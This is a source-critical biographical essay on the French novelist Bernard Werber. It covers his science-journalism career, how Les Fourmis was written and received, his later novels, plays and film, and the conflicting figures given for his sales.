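# Bernard Werber's career, from science journalist to best-selling novelist

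## Who is Bernard Werber, and how did Werber become a science journalist?

Bernard Werber is a French novelist best known for *Les Fourmis* (1991), a thriller about a family and an ant colony, published in English as *Empire of the Ants*. His books have sold 35 million copies and are available in more than 35 languages, according to *L'écrivain français Bernard Werber rencontre ses lecteurs chinois à Guangzhou* (2026), a Xinhua report on a library talk in southern China. He calls his work philosophy-fiction, meaning fiction that explores new ways of thinking rather than new technology. In *Bernard Werber, l'explorateur d'idées* (2019), the literature professor Patrick Bergeron observed that critics take little notice of his work.

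Bernard Werber was a reporter before he became a novelist. Much of what we know about those years comes from Werber himself, through interviews, talks and publishers' notes, and these accounts do not always agree.

### Toulouse

Werber was born in Toulouse on 18 September 1961 (SF Encyclopedia, *Werber, Bernard*). His earliest recorded piece of writing dates from seven years later. *Of Bugs and Men* (Armbruster, 2000), a Library of Congress write-up of a talk he gave there in September 2000, describes it as a four-page story called "Les Aventures d'une puce" ("The Adventures of a Flea"), about the daily life of humans as seen by a flea.

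Armbruster, a French specialist at the library, traces both Werber's reporting career and his ant novels to the themes and devices of this story. Four pages by a child are weak evidence for that claim. Werber was also 39 and had written three ant novels when he gave the talk, so he had good reason to remember the flea story and forget whatever else he wrote at seven. But the novels do use the same device. In Guangzhou he said he had chosen the novel over popular science because, as Xinhua paraphrased him, literature lets a reader see the world through an ant's eyes.

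According to Penguin's profile, *Bernard Werber*, he wrote stories from the age of 14 for a fanzine, an amateur magazine made by and for enthusiasts, and the experience later helped him in novels such as *L'Empire des anges* (2000). In 1975 he also spent three months in Israel and visited a kibbutz, a communal farming settlement, in Galilee. Forty years later, in *Bernard Werber Sees a Sci-Fi Future*, an interview for the Forward, Ivry asked him about the likeness between the kibbutz and the ants. Werber answered that he had seen only the good side, which gave "the impression of a perfect society", then praised ants for caring more about collective success than individual success.

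He had by then been interested in ants for a long time, if his own dating is right. He told the literary magazine *Lire* that he worked on his ant book every morning from the age of 16 to 28, according to Frey (1998), in *Bernard Werber victime de "ses" fourmis*. That would mean he started in 1977 or 1978, well before he trained as a journalist. Penguin instead says that his interest in science developed during his years on magazines. The author note on Penguin Random House's *Bernard Werber* says he studied ants as a hobby for fifteen years. The note is undated, so it may or may not support the early start. Fifteen years before the French edition of 1991 is 1976, but fifteen years before the American edition of 1998 is 1983, when he was already a journalism student.

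Which version is right affects how we understand Werber's whole career. If he started the ant novel first, he was already writing it as a teenager and then found a job that let him research it. If Penguin has the order right, the job led him to become a novelist. Frey's version deserves more weight because it is more specific and quotes Werber directly, although he was 37 and recalling his habits at 16.

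Werber first studied law and criminology in Toulouse, according to an unsigned profile published by Quais du Polar, a crime-fiction festival in Lyon. Frey names the same two subjects. Neither account gives a year, a degree, or a reason for his later change of course.

### Paris, Cambrai and Ivory Coast

Werber began studying journalism in Paris in 1982, when he was 20 or 21, according to Penguin. Quais du Polar identifies the school as the École supérieure de journalisme. In Paris he also discovered the American science-fiction writer Philip K. Dick. Dick was among the favourite authors on Werber's shelves when Frey visited in 1998, and at the Library of Congress two years later Werber named him as an important influence alongside Edgar Allan Poe. If Werber did begin his ant novel at 16, he started it several years before he discovered Dick. He told Frey that his models for the novel were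 Frank Herbert's *Dune* and Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*.

Werber's first newspaper job was in Cambrai, a small town in northern France. According to Quais du Polar, which doesn't name the paper, he covered weather, weddings, ceremonies "and other trivial events". He then won the News foundation's prize for the best young reporter, which allowed him to finance his first major report. The report was about the driver ants of Ivory Coast, which belong to the genus *Dorylus* and hunt in large columns.

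In July 2026, Werber gave his Chinese readers a different reason for the journey. Xinhua reported that he had gone to Ivory Coast specially for the novel, to watch the ants in real conditions, and had taken notes on how they fought together and divided their work. Xinhua's account doesn't include the prize or the newspaper. According to the festival, the reporting trip came first and inspired the book.

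The two accounts can be reconciled. A young reporter who had spent his mornings since 16 on a novel about ants might well choose ants when he won money for a report on any subject he liked. He could later truthfully describe the trip as research for either the report or the novel. The assignment can't have inspired the novel unless Werber was wrong about when he began writing it, but it may have changed the book a good deal.

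In a travel interview (Abécassis, *Bernard Werber*), Werber recalls that huge "magnan" ants almost ate him in the African jungle. Magnan is the French name for driver ants, so this was presumably the same trip. He tells the story between two others, about a car stuck among wild animals in Kenya and a rescue on the edge of a live volcano, and he plainly enjoys telling them. Driver ants can kill an animal that is tied up or penned in, but a healthy adult can normally walk away from a column.

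### Le Nouvel Observateur

According to Quais du Polar, Werber returned from Africa, freelanced for the national magazines *L'Événement*, *Le Point* and *VSD*, and then joined *Le Nouvel Observateur*. He spent seven years there as a science journalist. *Le Nouvel Observateur*, now *Le Nouvel Obs*, is a centre-left Paris weekly that took its modern form in 1964 and covers politics, society and culture. A science reporter at such a magazine writes for readers with no scientific training and has to interest them in science alongside political news.

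The accounts of Werber's career contain very little about what he wrote for the magazine. He told Abécassis that he had travelled practically round the world, at first for his reports as a science journalist. None of the profiles cites an article by title, names an editor he worked for, or identifies the publication that printed the report on the driver ants. This is a gap in his biography, given how much his publishers have made of his scientific background. The accounts give his job title, but they offer no way to judge how good a reporter he was or how much of the science in his novels he had first worked up for the magazine.

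Penguin says Werber spent "about a decade" at *Le Nouvel Observateur* and at *Eurêka*, the magazine of the Cité des sciences et de l'industrie, a science museum in Paris. Because this covers two employers, it does not contradict the festival's figure of seven years at one of them. The museum opened in 1986, so any work for its magazine probably dates from the second half of that period or later.

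Sources disagree on when Werber started at *Le Nouvel Observateur*. Armbruster says he worked there between 1983 and 1990. If Werber began journalism school in 1982, that left him about a year to study, report on weddings in Cambrai, win a prize, go to Ivory Coast and sell work to three magazines. The short career entry on Encyclopedia.com, *Werber, Bernard*, gives 1984 to 1990, which allows one more year. Even that is tight, because two academic years of study starting in the autumn of 1982 would not have ended until the summer of 1984.

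Werber may have joined *Le Nouvel Observateur* even later, because one of the publications he freelanced for, *L'Événement*, is most likely *L'Événement du jeudi*, the weekly that Jean-François Kahn launched in November 1984. If so, Werber either joined *Le Nouvel Observateur* at the very end of 1984 or afterwards, or was already writing for it while he sold articles elsewhere. The figure of seven years does not settle the starting year, since it fits both 1983 to 1990 and, if the first and last years are both counted, 1984 to 1990.

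These accounts can be reconciled in several ways. French journalism students often spend their summers at regional papers, which typically have them cover weather and weddings, so Werber may have worked in Cambrai while still a student. He may also have first sold something to the magazine in 1983 and taken a regular post later. Penguin's date of 1982 could also be wrong. No source confirms any of these explanations. Of the two start dates, 1984 is more plausible, and school, local paper, prize, Africa, freelancing and staff job probably didn't follow one another so neatly.

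Both of the dated accounts end the job in 1990, and neither explains why. It seems unlikely that he left to live by his books, since *Les Fourmis* did not come out until the following year and, by Frey's account, was slow to find readers. Werber told Frey that his years of morning work on the novel lasted until he was 28. He turned 29 in September 1990, so that work ended at about the same time as the job. For nearly all his time at the magazine, then, he was working on the novel each morning before he started his journalism.

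### Who vouches for the story

Having many sources adds little certainty here, because most of them trace back to Werber himself. Armbruster and Xinhua reported on different talks he gave, Frey and Abécassis interviewed him, and the two Penguin companies publish him in English. Quais du Polar printed its profile above a joke autobiography he wrote for the festival, in which he is "officially" a writer but this is only his cover. Encyclopedia.com's *Werber, Bernard* gives the address of his French publisher, Albin Michel, as his contact address, so the facts in the entry may have come from the publisher.

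The facts that don't depend on Werber's own word are mostly his books' publication dates, publishers and translations. The best supported part of his earlier career is the post at *Le Nouvel Observateur*. Four separate accounts mention it, and falsely claiming to have spent years at a national weekly would have been foolish when so many former colleagues could object. The festival's profile is the only source for Cambrai and the News foundation prize. The flea story comes from Werber's talk, and the fanzine is mentioned in a publisher's note. None of these claims is implausible, and nobody seems to have disputed them, but no independent source has confirmed them.

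Werber has also published a memoir, *Mémoires d'une fourmi* (2022). His agency's page, Agent Agitateur's *Bernard Werber*, dates it to 2020, but the catalogue of the French defence ministry's libraries and the press coverage both give 2022. The catalogue lists it as a 424-page autobiography and describes it as a tour of his books and their origins, with some advice on writing.

The memoir's form makes it even harder to use as evidence. It has 22 chapters, one for each major card of the tarot pack, and its author becomes a character in a novel, according to *Bernard Werber se fait tout petit* (2022), a notice in the doctors' newspaper *Le Quotidien du médecin*. Among the experiences that gave Werber his subjects, the notice lists lucid dreaming and regressive hypnosis, which is said to recover memories of past lives but is not an established way to recover real memories. The memoir may still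 be accurate about Cambrai and Paris. Werber is the obvious person to ask where a novel came from, but a dated contract or signed article would be better evidence of whether he joined *Le Nouvel Observateur* in 1983 or 1984, because a memoir would only be his own account again, nearly forty years after the event.

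## How was Les Fourmis written, and why did it succeed?

Werber told Frey that he worked on *Les Fourmis* in the mornings for twelve years, until he was 28, and produced a 1,500-page manuscript. He called it an "énorme chantier" (an enormous building site). Frey wrote that Werber then needed six years to find a publisher. Albin Michel finally took a chance on him and made him cut the book to 350 pages.

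### The manuscript

These dates can't all be right. Werber turned 28 in September 1989, and the book came out in 1991. If he had started a six-year search for a publisher when he stopped drafting, it would have lasted until at least 1995, by which time he had published two ant novels. For a six-year search to end some months before the 1991 publication, leaving time for cutting and printing, he must have begun approaching publishers in 1984 or 1985, when he was about 23. He probably had a complete version by then and kept rewriting it in the mornings while publishers turned it down. Both figures could then be right, with the search starting before he finished writing. Frey quotes Werber directly on the twelve years of mornings, but the remark about the finished manuscript is her own summary, so the mistake may be hers.

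If so, the book that Albin Michel bought may have had little in common with what he was writing at 16, and he had time to work in what he had seen in Ivory Coast. Xinhua reported that he told his audience in Guangzhou he had gathered enough material in Ivory Coast for a popular science book. It's hard to say how much of it reached print. The ants in the novel are red wood ants, *Formica rufa*, rather than driver ants. Red wood ants build large mounds in European woodland, and the novel's colony is in a park near Paris. His notes on how driver ants fight in groups would have been most useful for the battle scenes, but Albin Michel had him cut seven of the eight battles.

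Werber described the published version to Frey as the "clip", or music video, of the original. By page count, he cut more than three quarters of it, though a typed page usually holds less than a printed one. The cut was probably good for the book, since few readers would have bought 1,500 pages about ants from an unknown writer. Some of the discarded material may have gone into the sequel, *Le Jour des fourmis* (1992). Werber had spent twelve years on the first novel, but the 463-page sequel came out only a year after it.

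He also told Frey that no novelist had used the theme before. H. G. Wells had published a short story, "The Empire of the Ants", in 1905, so the claim holds at best for novels. Werber gave the scientist in his book the surname Wells, which suggests that he knew the story.

### Two plots and an encyclopedia

*Les Fourmis* alternates between humans and ants. In the human plot, Jonathan Wells inherits a house in Paris from his uncle Edmond, an entomologist, along with a warning about the cellar. He goes down anyway and doesn't return. Relatives and others go after him and disappear too.

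In the ant plot, a male called the 327th is out with a foraging party when something from above kills all the others at once. He suspects that another species has a secret weapon. He tries to reach the queen and rouse the colony, with the help of a winged female, the 56th, and a soldier, the 103,683rd. A secret group inside the colony pursues him to suppress the news. Both plots are mysteries whose answers lie underground, and they meet beneath the anthill, where the missing humans are living.

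Between these scenes, Werber places extracts from the Encyclopedia of Relative and Absolute Knowledge, which he presents as the late Edmond Wells's notebook. A thriller about ants needs a lot of explanation, which would slow the story down if characters stopped to give it. Using the extracts let Werber keep the explanations short and separate from the action.

He may have got the idea from *Dune*, one of his two models for the novel. Frank Herbert opens the chapters of *Dune* with passages from invented books. Those passages concern an imaginary empire, but many of Werber's are about the real world and resemble the short items a science reporter writes for a magazine.

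Werber soon collected the entries, mostly from the ant novels, in *Le livre secret des fourmis* (1993), an illustrated book of 134 pages. By 2019 the encyclopedia was in its fourth version and had more than a thousand entries, according to Bergeron. He thought that it was key to understanding Werber's imagination and that readers should read it a little at a time rather than all at once.

In the novel, Edmond Wells leaves his family the riddle of how to make four equilateral triangles out of six matches. It can't be done on a flat table, so they have to build upwards and make a pyramid with a triangular base, which has six edges and four faces. The riddle shows what Werber wanted from the novel. He described his approach to fiction in similar terms when he told Ivry, "To understand the system, we must extract ourselves from it."

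### A machine for talking to ants

Edmond Wells's translating machine shows how Werber turns biology into a story. The episode starts from the fact that ants coordinate mainly through pheromones, chemicals that one ant releases and others detect, while people rely mainly on sound, sight and touch. The ecologists Ellison and Gotelli (2021) discuss the machine for this reason in *Ants (Hymenoptera: Formicidae) and Humans*, a review of how people have imagined and used ants.

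Werber then treats the chemicals as a language. A chemist could in principle identify the molecules in a message and make more of them, and in the novel Edmond Wells builds a machine that translates between human words and chemical signals. The novel goes beyond the science when its ants discuss evidence and plot against one another. Real ants can raise an alarm or mark a trail with pheromones, but nobody has shown that they form anything like sentences.

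Then the machine fails, and Wells blames himself. "We cannot even understand other human beings," he says, so how could he have expected to understand ants? The line shifts the problem from chemistry to people. He now hopes only that ants might teach us to make jam from honeydew, the sugary liquid that greenfly excrete, to grow mushrooms their way, or to boil insects out of their shells so that they taste like shrimp.

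Even this comic list contains some biology. Wood ants collect honeydew, and some ants farm fungus, but those are the leafcutters and their relatives in the Americas. French wood ants don't farm it. Wells is talking about ants in general, but a reader could easily think that one colony does everything on the list.

Elsewhere in the novel, Werber stays closer to fact. A character proposes using "russet ants" against forest parasites, and foresters have tried this with red wood ants. They introduced *Formica paralugubris* across Italy, and from there to Canada, hoping to control leaf-eating insects. The ants established themselves, but Ellison and Gotelli report that their effect on the pests is poorly documented. They suggest that more people may have learned of the idea from Werber's novel than from the research.

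### What the ants stand for

Werber told Frey that the ants were only a pretext for talking about us. He said he had challenged himself to make them likeable "when they are not". He told Ivry that the novel was an attempt to give people perspective by showing them the world from an infinitely small viewpoint.

He also gave Ivry a reason for choosing ants. Ivry had asked about the legend in which King Solomon debates with a queen ant, which Werber had once named as an inspiration for the book. Werber replied that ants were on Earth 120 million years ago, long before us, and so "may understand many more things than we do". He added that people are wrong to dislike being compared to ants, because ants are a successful species. Together with his memories of the kibbutz he visited at 14, these remarks make it sound as if he holds up the anthill as a model for human society.

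Werber's novels are less admiring of ants than his interviews are. On the back cover of *Les Fourmis* (1991), the publisher promised slaves, mercenaries and terribly destructive weapons, and the plot depends on ants who hide the truth from their own colony. Armbruster nevertheless called the novel a work of pacifist advocacy. That is an odd description of a book that once had eight battles, but the sequel helps to explain the description. In *Le Jour des fourmis*, humans and ants try to wipe each other out, and each side has to understand its enemy better to fight it. Some of the ants come to worship humans, whom they call Fingers, as gods, while the people trapped under the nest behave more and more like ants.

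The third novel, *La révolution des fourmis* (1996), compares humans and ants even more evenly. According to the publisher's summary, humans might envy ants their harmony with nature, their lack of fear and their "absolute communication", and ants might envy humans their humour, love and art.

Biologists have a more basic objection to learning from ants at all. Deborah Gordon, who studies ant colonies, wrote that "there are no morals to be taken from the ants," a line that Ellison and Gotelli quote with approval. In a 2012 public lecture, *Les fourmis, un monde fascinant*, the ant specialist Alain Lenoir explained that worker ants are sterile and cannot survive alone. They have to live in a colony, whereas members of a kibbutz have agreed to share and can leave. Ants may be a good way to get readers thinking about cooperation, but their success is no evidence that people could organise themselves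 in the same way.

### What ant specialists made of the science

The publisher also claimed on the back cover that "the most rigorous scientific data" lay behind every page. Specialists have been friendly to the novel, but those who mention it mostly treat it as part of popular culture and don't check it fact by fact. Ellison and Gotelli discuss it alongside Ant-Man. Lenoir, who worked at the University of Tours, showed its four ant heroes in his lecture between La Fontaine and animated films, before turning to the biology. The ecologist Franck Courchamp wrote the scientific content for a comic book, Courchamp and Ughetti's *La guerre des fourmis* (2019), which has a preface by Werber. Courchamp presumably didn't think Werber's name would harm a science book, but the preface is little evidence of the novel's accuracy.

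In *Les Fourmis*, Werber correctly makes his ant soldier female, calling her "la soldate", with a feminine ending. Naturalists have known since the 1700s that worker ants are female, but Ellison and Gotelli complain that Thoreau, Mark Twain and the makers of *Antz* all turned ant soldiers into males. Werber took more liberty with the 327th, a male who forages, since real male ants live to mate and don't go foraging. He also invented the novels' "absolute communication", in which two ants join antennae and share their thoughts directly.

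Readers without any training can't easily tell which parts are fact and which are invented. Tasha Robinson made this complaint in *Bernard Werber: Empire of the Ants* (2002), a review for the A.V. Club. She thought the ants were better developed than the humans but still served as tools for a long entomology lecture, aimed at people who didn't know enough to question it. The criticism is fair, and Albin Michel made the problem worse by promising so much rigour on the back cover. If it had promised less, readers would have had little reason to object to a conspiracy among ants.

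### A slow success

Werber was deeply gloomy on the day the book appeared. He told Frey that he had fought for years to get it published and that by then his life had no meaning. The book sold slowly at first. According to Frey, interest first grew after *Caractères*, Bernard Rapp's television programme about books, and then spread by word of mouth.

Frey is the only source for *Caractères*' role, but there are other signs of early interest. The book club France Loisirs published its own hardback, Werber's *Les fourmis* (1991), in November of that year. The readers of *Sciences et Avenir*, a popular-science monthly, also gave the novel their prize for 1991. A book club is unlikely to print a novel that nobody wants, so the novel probably found readers within months.

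Werber's breakthrough came with *Le Jour des fourmis* in 1992. Frey says this second volume turned him into a phenomenon and made him France's "Monsieur Fourmis", whom people took for an expert hopelessly in love with ants. Albin Michel took advantage of his popularity. The encyclopedia volume followed in 1993, and a 58-page comic version, Werber and Serres's *Les fourmis*, in 1994. The paperback of the first novel went through at least 14 printings between 1993 and 2013.

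The critics don't do much to explain why so many people liked the book, because several of them disliked what set it apart. The SF Encyclopedia's *Werber, Bernard* describes a mixture of horror and philosophical discourse, with ample "infodumps" (blocks of explanation) and a detached tone unlike that of most English-language fiction on such themes. Tucson Weekly's *High Hopes* (1998) was kinder. Its reviewer thought the politics of the anthill, so unlike those of human institutions, drove the story, and wanted more of the ants' taste-based language.

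The explanations that bored some reviewers were useful to teachers. Armbruster reports that *Les Fourmis* became a cult favourite in France and that philosophy and natural science classes were using it. Frey noticed that its readers were young and wondered whether this was because Werber had begun it as an adolescent. A simpler reason is that Werber deliberately wrote so that children as well as adults could understand him.

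The subject probably mattered more than the author's name. In 1994 Werber published *Les Thanatonautes*, a novel about explorers of the land of the dead, which by Frey's account got no reviews and few readers. He went back to ants "out of rage", she wrote, and to his despair the third volume went straight onto the best-seller lists. One failure doesn't prove much, but readers didn't follow him to a new subject even though he had kept the same publisher.

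That third volume, *La révolution des fourmis*, was published in 1996, not 1995 as Armbruster states. It carries a 1996 copyright, and its bibliographic record dates the legal deposit, the copy that French law requires for the national collection, to May 1996. The 533-page novel brings together Julie Pinson, a rebellious student, and the soldier from the first book, whose number Werber had by then shortened to 103rd.

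By the time Frey visited him two years later, Werber was tired of the subject. He told her he loved ants the way Jules Verne loved submarines. He had got rid of his own ants when he moved house. The only one left in the flat was a resin model for the computer images in a planned film.

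## What did Werber write and direct after the ants?

Werber first tried to move away from ants with *Les Thanatonautes* (1994), which came out between the second and third ant books and sold badly. In it, the researcher Michael Pinson and his friend Raoul Razorbak treat death as an unexplored continent. Volunteers risk their lives to go there and come back, and the explorers gradually map its zones. Between scenes Werber puts passages about the afterlife from the world's myths and scriptures, much as he used the encyclopedia in *Les Fourmis*. He told Frey that the book's failure had affected him deeply because he thought it was his most daring.

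In 1998 Werber began a sequel anyway. Frey thought he had in mind that *Les Fourmis* had also reached its readers only after a second volume. In *L'Empire des anges* (2000), Pinson has died and become a guardian angel. In *Nous les dieux* (2004), *Le Souffle des dieux* (2005) and *Le Mystère des dieux* (2007), he studies at a school for gods, where each pupil looks after a people. Edmond Wells, the dead entomologist of *Les Fourmis*, appears among both the angels and the gods.

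The series seems to have rescued its first book, *Les Thanatonautes*. Members of LibraryThing, a site where readers catalogue their books, list 599 copies of it, second only to *Les Fourmis* among Werber's books and five more than *Le Jour des fourmis*. They are hardly typical readers, but the book has clearly found an audience. Jhoo (2026), in *Bernard Werber to headline Gyeonggi Library book talk*, put it first among his "international hits". Ruperti's (2015) master's thesis, *Écriture de l'espace et espaces de l'écriture dans la trilogie des dieux*, examines the treatment of space in the gods trilogy.

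### Two detectives and the name Katzenberg

*Le Père de nos pères* (1998) is about why humans appeared on Earth. Werber told Frey that two small detectives investigating a small crime run into an immense question. The trail leads to Africa and to pigs, whose organs Frey described as the most compatible with ours. That compatibility is poor evidence about human origins. Pigs interest transplant surgeons because their organs are about the right size and they are easy to breed, but our closest living relatives are chimpanzees and bonobos.

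The detectives are Lucrèce Nemrod, a young magazine reporter, and Isidore Katzenberg, who lives in a water tower with dolphins. Werber brought them back in *L'Ultime secret* (2001), about the brain, and *Le Rire du cyclope* (2010), about humour. He had been a journalist himself, and a reporter's assignment gave him a simple way to send characters from one expert to the next.

Ivry asked what Isidore's Jewish-sounding surname added to the character. Werber replied that there had been a plan to film *Les Fourmis* in the United States, and that the person selling the rights had approached Jeffrey Katzenberg of DreamWorks. By his account, Katzenberg told Werber's representatives at Canal+, the French television company, that he would make a film about ants but pay nothing for the rights, and then launched production of *Antz* (1998). Werber considered suing, heard that it would cost too much,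 and gave the name Katzenberg to "the fellow who causes the most trouble to my hero". He added that he liked the name anyway, because it means "cat mountain" in German.

This is only Werber's version, and Ivry printed no reply from Katzenberg or DreamWorks. When John Lasseter of Pixar accused Katzenberg of taking the idea for *Antz* from *A Bug's Life*, Katzenberg traced the film to a pitch that Tim Johnson, later one of its directors, had made in 1991. If the studio already had its own ant story, it would have had little reason to buy a French one. It also didn't need the rights to Werber's novel unless it copied from it, since copyright protects how an author tells a story, not the idea of a story about ants.

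Some film project did exist, because the resin ant in Werber's flat in 1998 was a model for one, though Frey didn't say who was making the film. The explanation of the name is harder to accept, because Isidore is one of the two heroes, and naming a hero after someone would be an odd way to take revenge.

### A spaceship and a cat with a USB port

*Le Papillon des étoiles* (2006) opens on a world of pollution, terrorism, epidemics and war. The space engineer Yves Kramer decides that the last hope is to flee. With a few allies, including a billionaire, he builds a ship 32 kilometres long, driven by the pressure of light on enormous sails, to carry 144,000 chosen people on a voyage of more than a thousand years. Werber can thus start a society from nothing, under his own rules, and follow it for some forty generations. The passengers begin as peaceful equals who take ants as their example and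 go by a first name and a number, such as Yves-1 or Zoé-27, like the numbered ants of the first novel. Then rebels seize a landing shuttle to return to Earth, and over the centuries the others go back to fighting and dominating one another. The founders of the new humanity end up strangely like the characters of Genesis. Bergeron credited Werber with remembering that every utopia has some dystopia in it.

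When Ivry asked him where people would go, Werber compared the voyage to Moses leading the Jews out of Egypt and to Columbus's voyage. The Columbus comparison is awkward because people already lived in the Americas. In October 2025 his publisher, Albin Michel, released a comic version of the story with the artist Jean-Michel Ponzio. The book distributor SIDE's listing, *Le Papillon des étoiles (BD)*, describes it as a journey of 1,200 years.

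In *Demain les chats* (2016), Werber returned to telling a story through an animal. The narrator is Bastet, a cat in Montmartre who believes that humans exist to serve her. Pythagoras, the cat next door, is a former laboratory animal with a USB socket in his head, his "Third Eye", which he uses to go online and learn human history. He teaches it to Bastet as civil war breaks out in Paris. Werber uses these lessons to give readers information, as he used Edmond Wells's notebook in *Les Fourmis*. Bastet also gives him a single comic voice, which the ants couldn't, and she misunderstands humans from the first page. She dreams of communicating with other species, falls for the singing of Maria Callas, and joins with humans and a lion called Hannibal against an army of rats.

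Bergeron compared the book with Pierre Boulle's *La planète des singes* and Jacques Spitz's *La guerre des mouches*. In those older novels, apes or flies rise at humanity's expense, whereas Werber's cats and people can help each other, the cats by purring and the people with music. The rats, however, are villains. Two more cat novels followed, *Sa majesté des chats* (2019) and *La Planète des chats* (2020).

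Werber has also invented new species to put beside ours, with miniature people in the *Troisième Humanité* trilogy (2012 to 2014) and hybrids in *Le Temps des chimères* (2023). In the latter, a character named Alice Kammerer sees several kinds of human as a way to imitate biodiversity, according to the press sheet from its publisher, Albin Michel. The plot centers on whether the old kind can live with the new ones.

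### Past lives and the flat Earth

*Le sixième sommeil* (2015) applies the method of *Les Thanatonautes* to sleep. Jacques Klein, a student of neurophysiology, looks for a sixth stage of sleep in which a trained dreamer can talk to a past or future self. The first five stages follow an older textbook scheme, and Werber invented the sixth. Jacques's mother, a sleep doctor who led secret research into that stage, has disappeared. His future self meets him on an island of pink sand and warns him that her life is in danger, and he has to go to Malaysia to help her.

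*La Boîte de Pandore* (2018) explores memory. René Toledano, a history teacher, goes to a hypnotist's show and comes away believing that in a past life he was a corporal who died in the First World War. He learns to hypnotise himself and works back through earlier lives, including a Cambodian monk, a French countess and a Sicilian galley slave, to Geb, an 821-year-old giant who lived in Atlantis 112 lives ago. His colleague Élodie raises the objection a psychologist would make, that the hypnotist has planted false memories, but this does little to deter him.

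*La Valse des âmes* (2024) sends its hero through lives in prehistory, Egypt, Sumer and Greece to prevent the end of civilisation. Werber said in Seoul that a psychic had once told him he had lived 111 past lives, which he can't verify (Park, 2026, *French author urges Korean readers to follow inner calling over material success*). His present life would make 112, so he may have given René his own number.

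LibraryThing dates *La Voix de l'arbre* ("The Voice of the Tree") to 2025. The hero of *Au bord du monde* (2026), Lucien Loiseau, is a science journalist, as Werber once was. He is short of money, and his career and private life are falling apart. He plans a short article gently mocking people who believe that the Earth is flat, which he thinks will be an easy subject. He meets the believers, their influencers and the scientists who make a living from the controversy, and finds that a false idea can become impossible to challenge if enough people repeat it. These details need some caution because they come from Le Blog du Livre Audio's *Au bord du monde, de Bernard Werber*, a page promoting the audiobook, rather than from a publisher's notice.

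### Plays and films

In Werber's play *Nos amis les humains*, published in 2003, extraterrestrials kidnap a man and a woman and keep them like animals in a cage, a "humainière", hoping they will breed. The two are an unlikely couple. Raoul is a scientist who dislikes people and Samantha is a romantic tiger tamer, according to SIDE's *Nos amis les humains*. The play was cheap to stage because it needed only one cage and two actors, and Jean-Christophe Barc put it on in 2004 with himself and Audrey Dana. In 2011 Barc also produced Werber's second play, *Bienvenue au paradis*, in which a dead judge has to stand trial in heaven.

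Werber told Ivry that he meant *Nos amis les humains* to show the world from an infinitely distant point, the opposite of the ant's view in *Les Fourmis*. He used the idea again on screen. He had already made two short films, *La Reine de nacre* (2001) and *Les Humains* (2003), but he said in Nice Premium's *Bernard Werber, our friend the earthling* that short films have no audience outside festivals.

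The feature, *Nos amis les Terriens*, came out in France on 18 April 2007. Unifrance, which promotes French cinema abroad, lists Claude Lelouch as producer, Werber as writer and director, and the actor Pierre Arditi as the voice. Werber credited the film's existence to his friendship with Lelouch, who had won the Palme d'Or for *Un homme et une femme*.

The film is styled as a wildlife documentary made by extraterrestrials about humans. It follows two couples, and the extraterrestrials shut the husband of one and the wife of the other in an invisible cage. Werber shot part of it from a distance through a long lens, as if he were filming gorillas. He used four cameras and more than 200 extras. He cut a two-hour version to under an hour and a half because cinemas find that length easier to schedule.

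Nice Premium asked why the film left out war. Werber answered that he had imagined someone finding an anthill in a forest and starting to film, and that this person would be very unlucky to arrive in the middle of a battle. This reasoning is reasonable for a mock documentary, but striking from a man who had put eight battles into a novel about an anthill. The film does show the slaughter of a chicken and the birth of a child, and Werber complained that audiences accustomed to screen violence found the birth shocking.

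Before the film's release, Werber said his view of humans would depend on how many of them came to see it. It had opened the Montreal World Film Festival in August 2006, according to TCM's *Nos Amis Les Terriens*, but it doesn't seem to have drawn many people to French cinemas. AllMovie's *Nos amis les Terriens* lists a box office of $223,274, without a source. At around eight dollars a ticket, that would be about 28,000 people, a small audience for a novelist with millions of readers.

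Rotten Tomatoes lists no critics' reviews for *Nos amis les terriens* and an audience score of 55% from fewer than 50 ratings. The entry is not fully reliable, since it also lists the film as a documentary and Arditi as its director. One viewer on the site found the film clumsy, charmless and very low-budget, but thought the idea was catchy enough to excuse these faults. Werber has not directed another feature.

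### Philosophy-fiction and its critics

Werber calls these books, plays and films philosophy-fiction. In a 2005 interview that Bergeron quoted, he said philosophy-fiction deals in "new ways of thinking" and not technology. He picks a question, invents a place from which to look at it, and sends someone there. The place can be an anthill, a spaceship, a cat's head or the land of the dead.

The term describes Werber's interests better than it names a separate genre. Science-fiction writers, including Herbert and Dick, whom Werber admires, have always used invented worlds to try out ideas. His plots also depend on gadgets more than the definition suggests. The plot of *Demain les chats*, for example, would not work without the USB socket. But the label does separate him from writers who try to make the technology plausible, because he rarely cares how a machine works once it has served the plot.

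Bergeron enjoyed Werber's ideas but was hard on the novels, calling him a better fabulist than novelist. He complained that the ideal societies Werber sets against a dark view of humanity often turn into candy-pink utopias, and wrote, "Kitsch one day, kitsch always." The spaceship in *Le Papillon des étoiles* has a town called Paradis-Ville, a mauve lake and phosphorescent rabbits. Geb's city in *La Boîte de Pandore* has no government, army, work or money, and its people travel in boats pulled by dolphins.

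In 1998, Frey had made a related complaint, that the characters of *Le père de nos pères* lacked subtlety and fell short of the book's ambition. Werber didn't really dispute this. He said he didn't understand his fellow humans, admitted he put action before psychology, and called himself "the anti-Marguerite Duras", after the novelist of desire and silence.

That is a fair answer to Frey. Readers don't choose a thriller about an anthill for its heroes' inner lives, and fables have always had simple characters. It is a much weaker answer to Bergeron's point about the utopias, because an ideal society is one of Werber's ideas, not psychology he has chosen to skip. Mem-set, a city without work or money, raises obvious questions about who grows the food and who settles quarrels, and Bergeron quotes the narrator's assurance that it has no farming either. *Le Papillon des étoiles* is the better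 book in this respect, because Werber lets its society go wrong.

Werber has made more effort to engage his readers than his critics. He tells readers what music he listened to while writing, and he leaves pages at the end of *Le sixième sommeil* for them to record their dreams. In *Depuis l'au-delà* (2017), about a murdered writer looking for his killer, he invites readers to compose their own epitaph and obituary.

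### Sales and the Korean readership

Published figures for Werber's sales differ. Park reported in The Korea Times in June 2026 that his books had sold 23 million copies worldwide in 35 languages. Three weeks later, Xinhua put the total at 35 million. Agent Agitateur, Werber's agency, says more than 35 million in 57 languages. None of them says who counted the sales, and the last two figures may well have the same origin.

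Around the start of 2016, Ivry put Werber's total sales at more than 20 million copies after some 25 years of publishing, or about 800,000 a year. Werber would have had to sell about 1.5 million a year since then to reach 35 million by 2026, or slow to about 300,000 a year to reach only 23 million. Either is possible, but both rates are far from his earlier average, so the real total may lie somewhere in between.

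The agency's page gives another reason to be careful with the higher figure. Agent Agitateur credits *Les Fourmis* alone with more than 20 million copies, the total Ivry gave for all the books together. In 1998, Frey put sales of the three ant novels at "a few million." The agency's figure is probably an old career total mistakenly applied to a single title.

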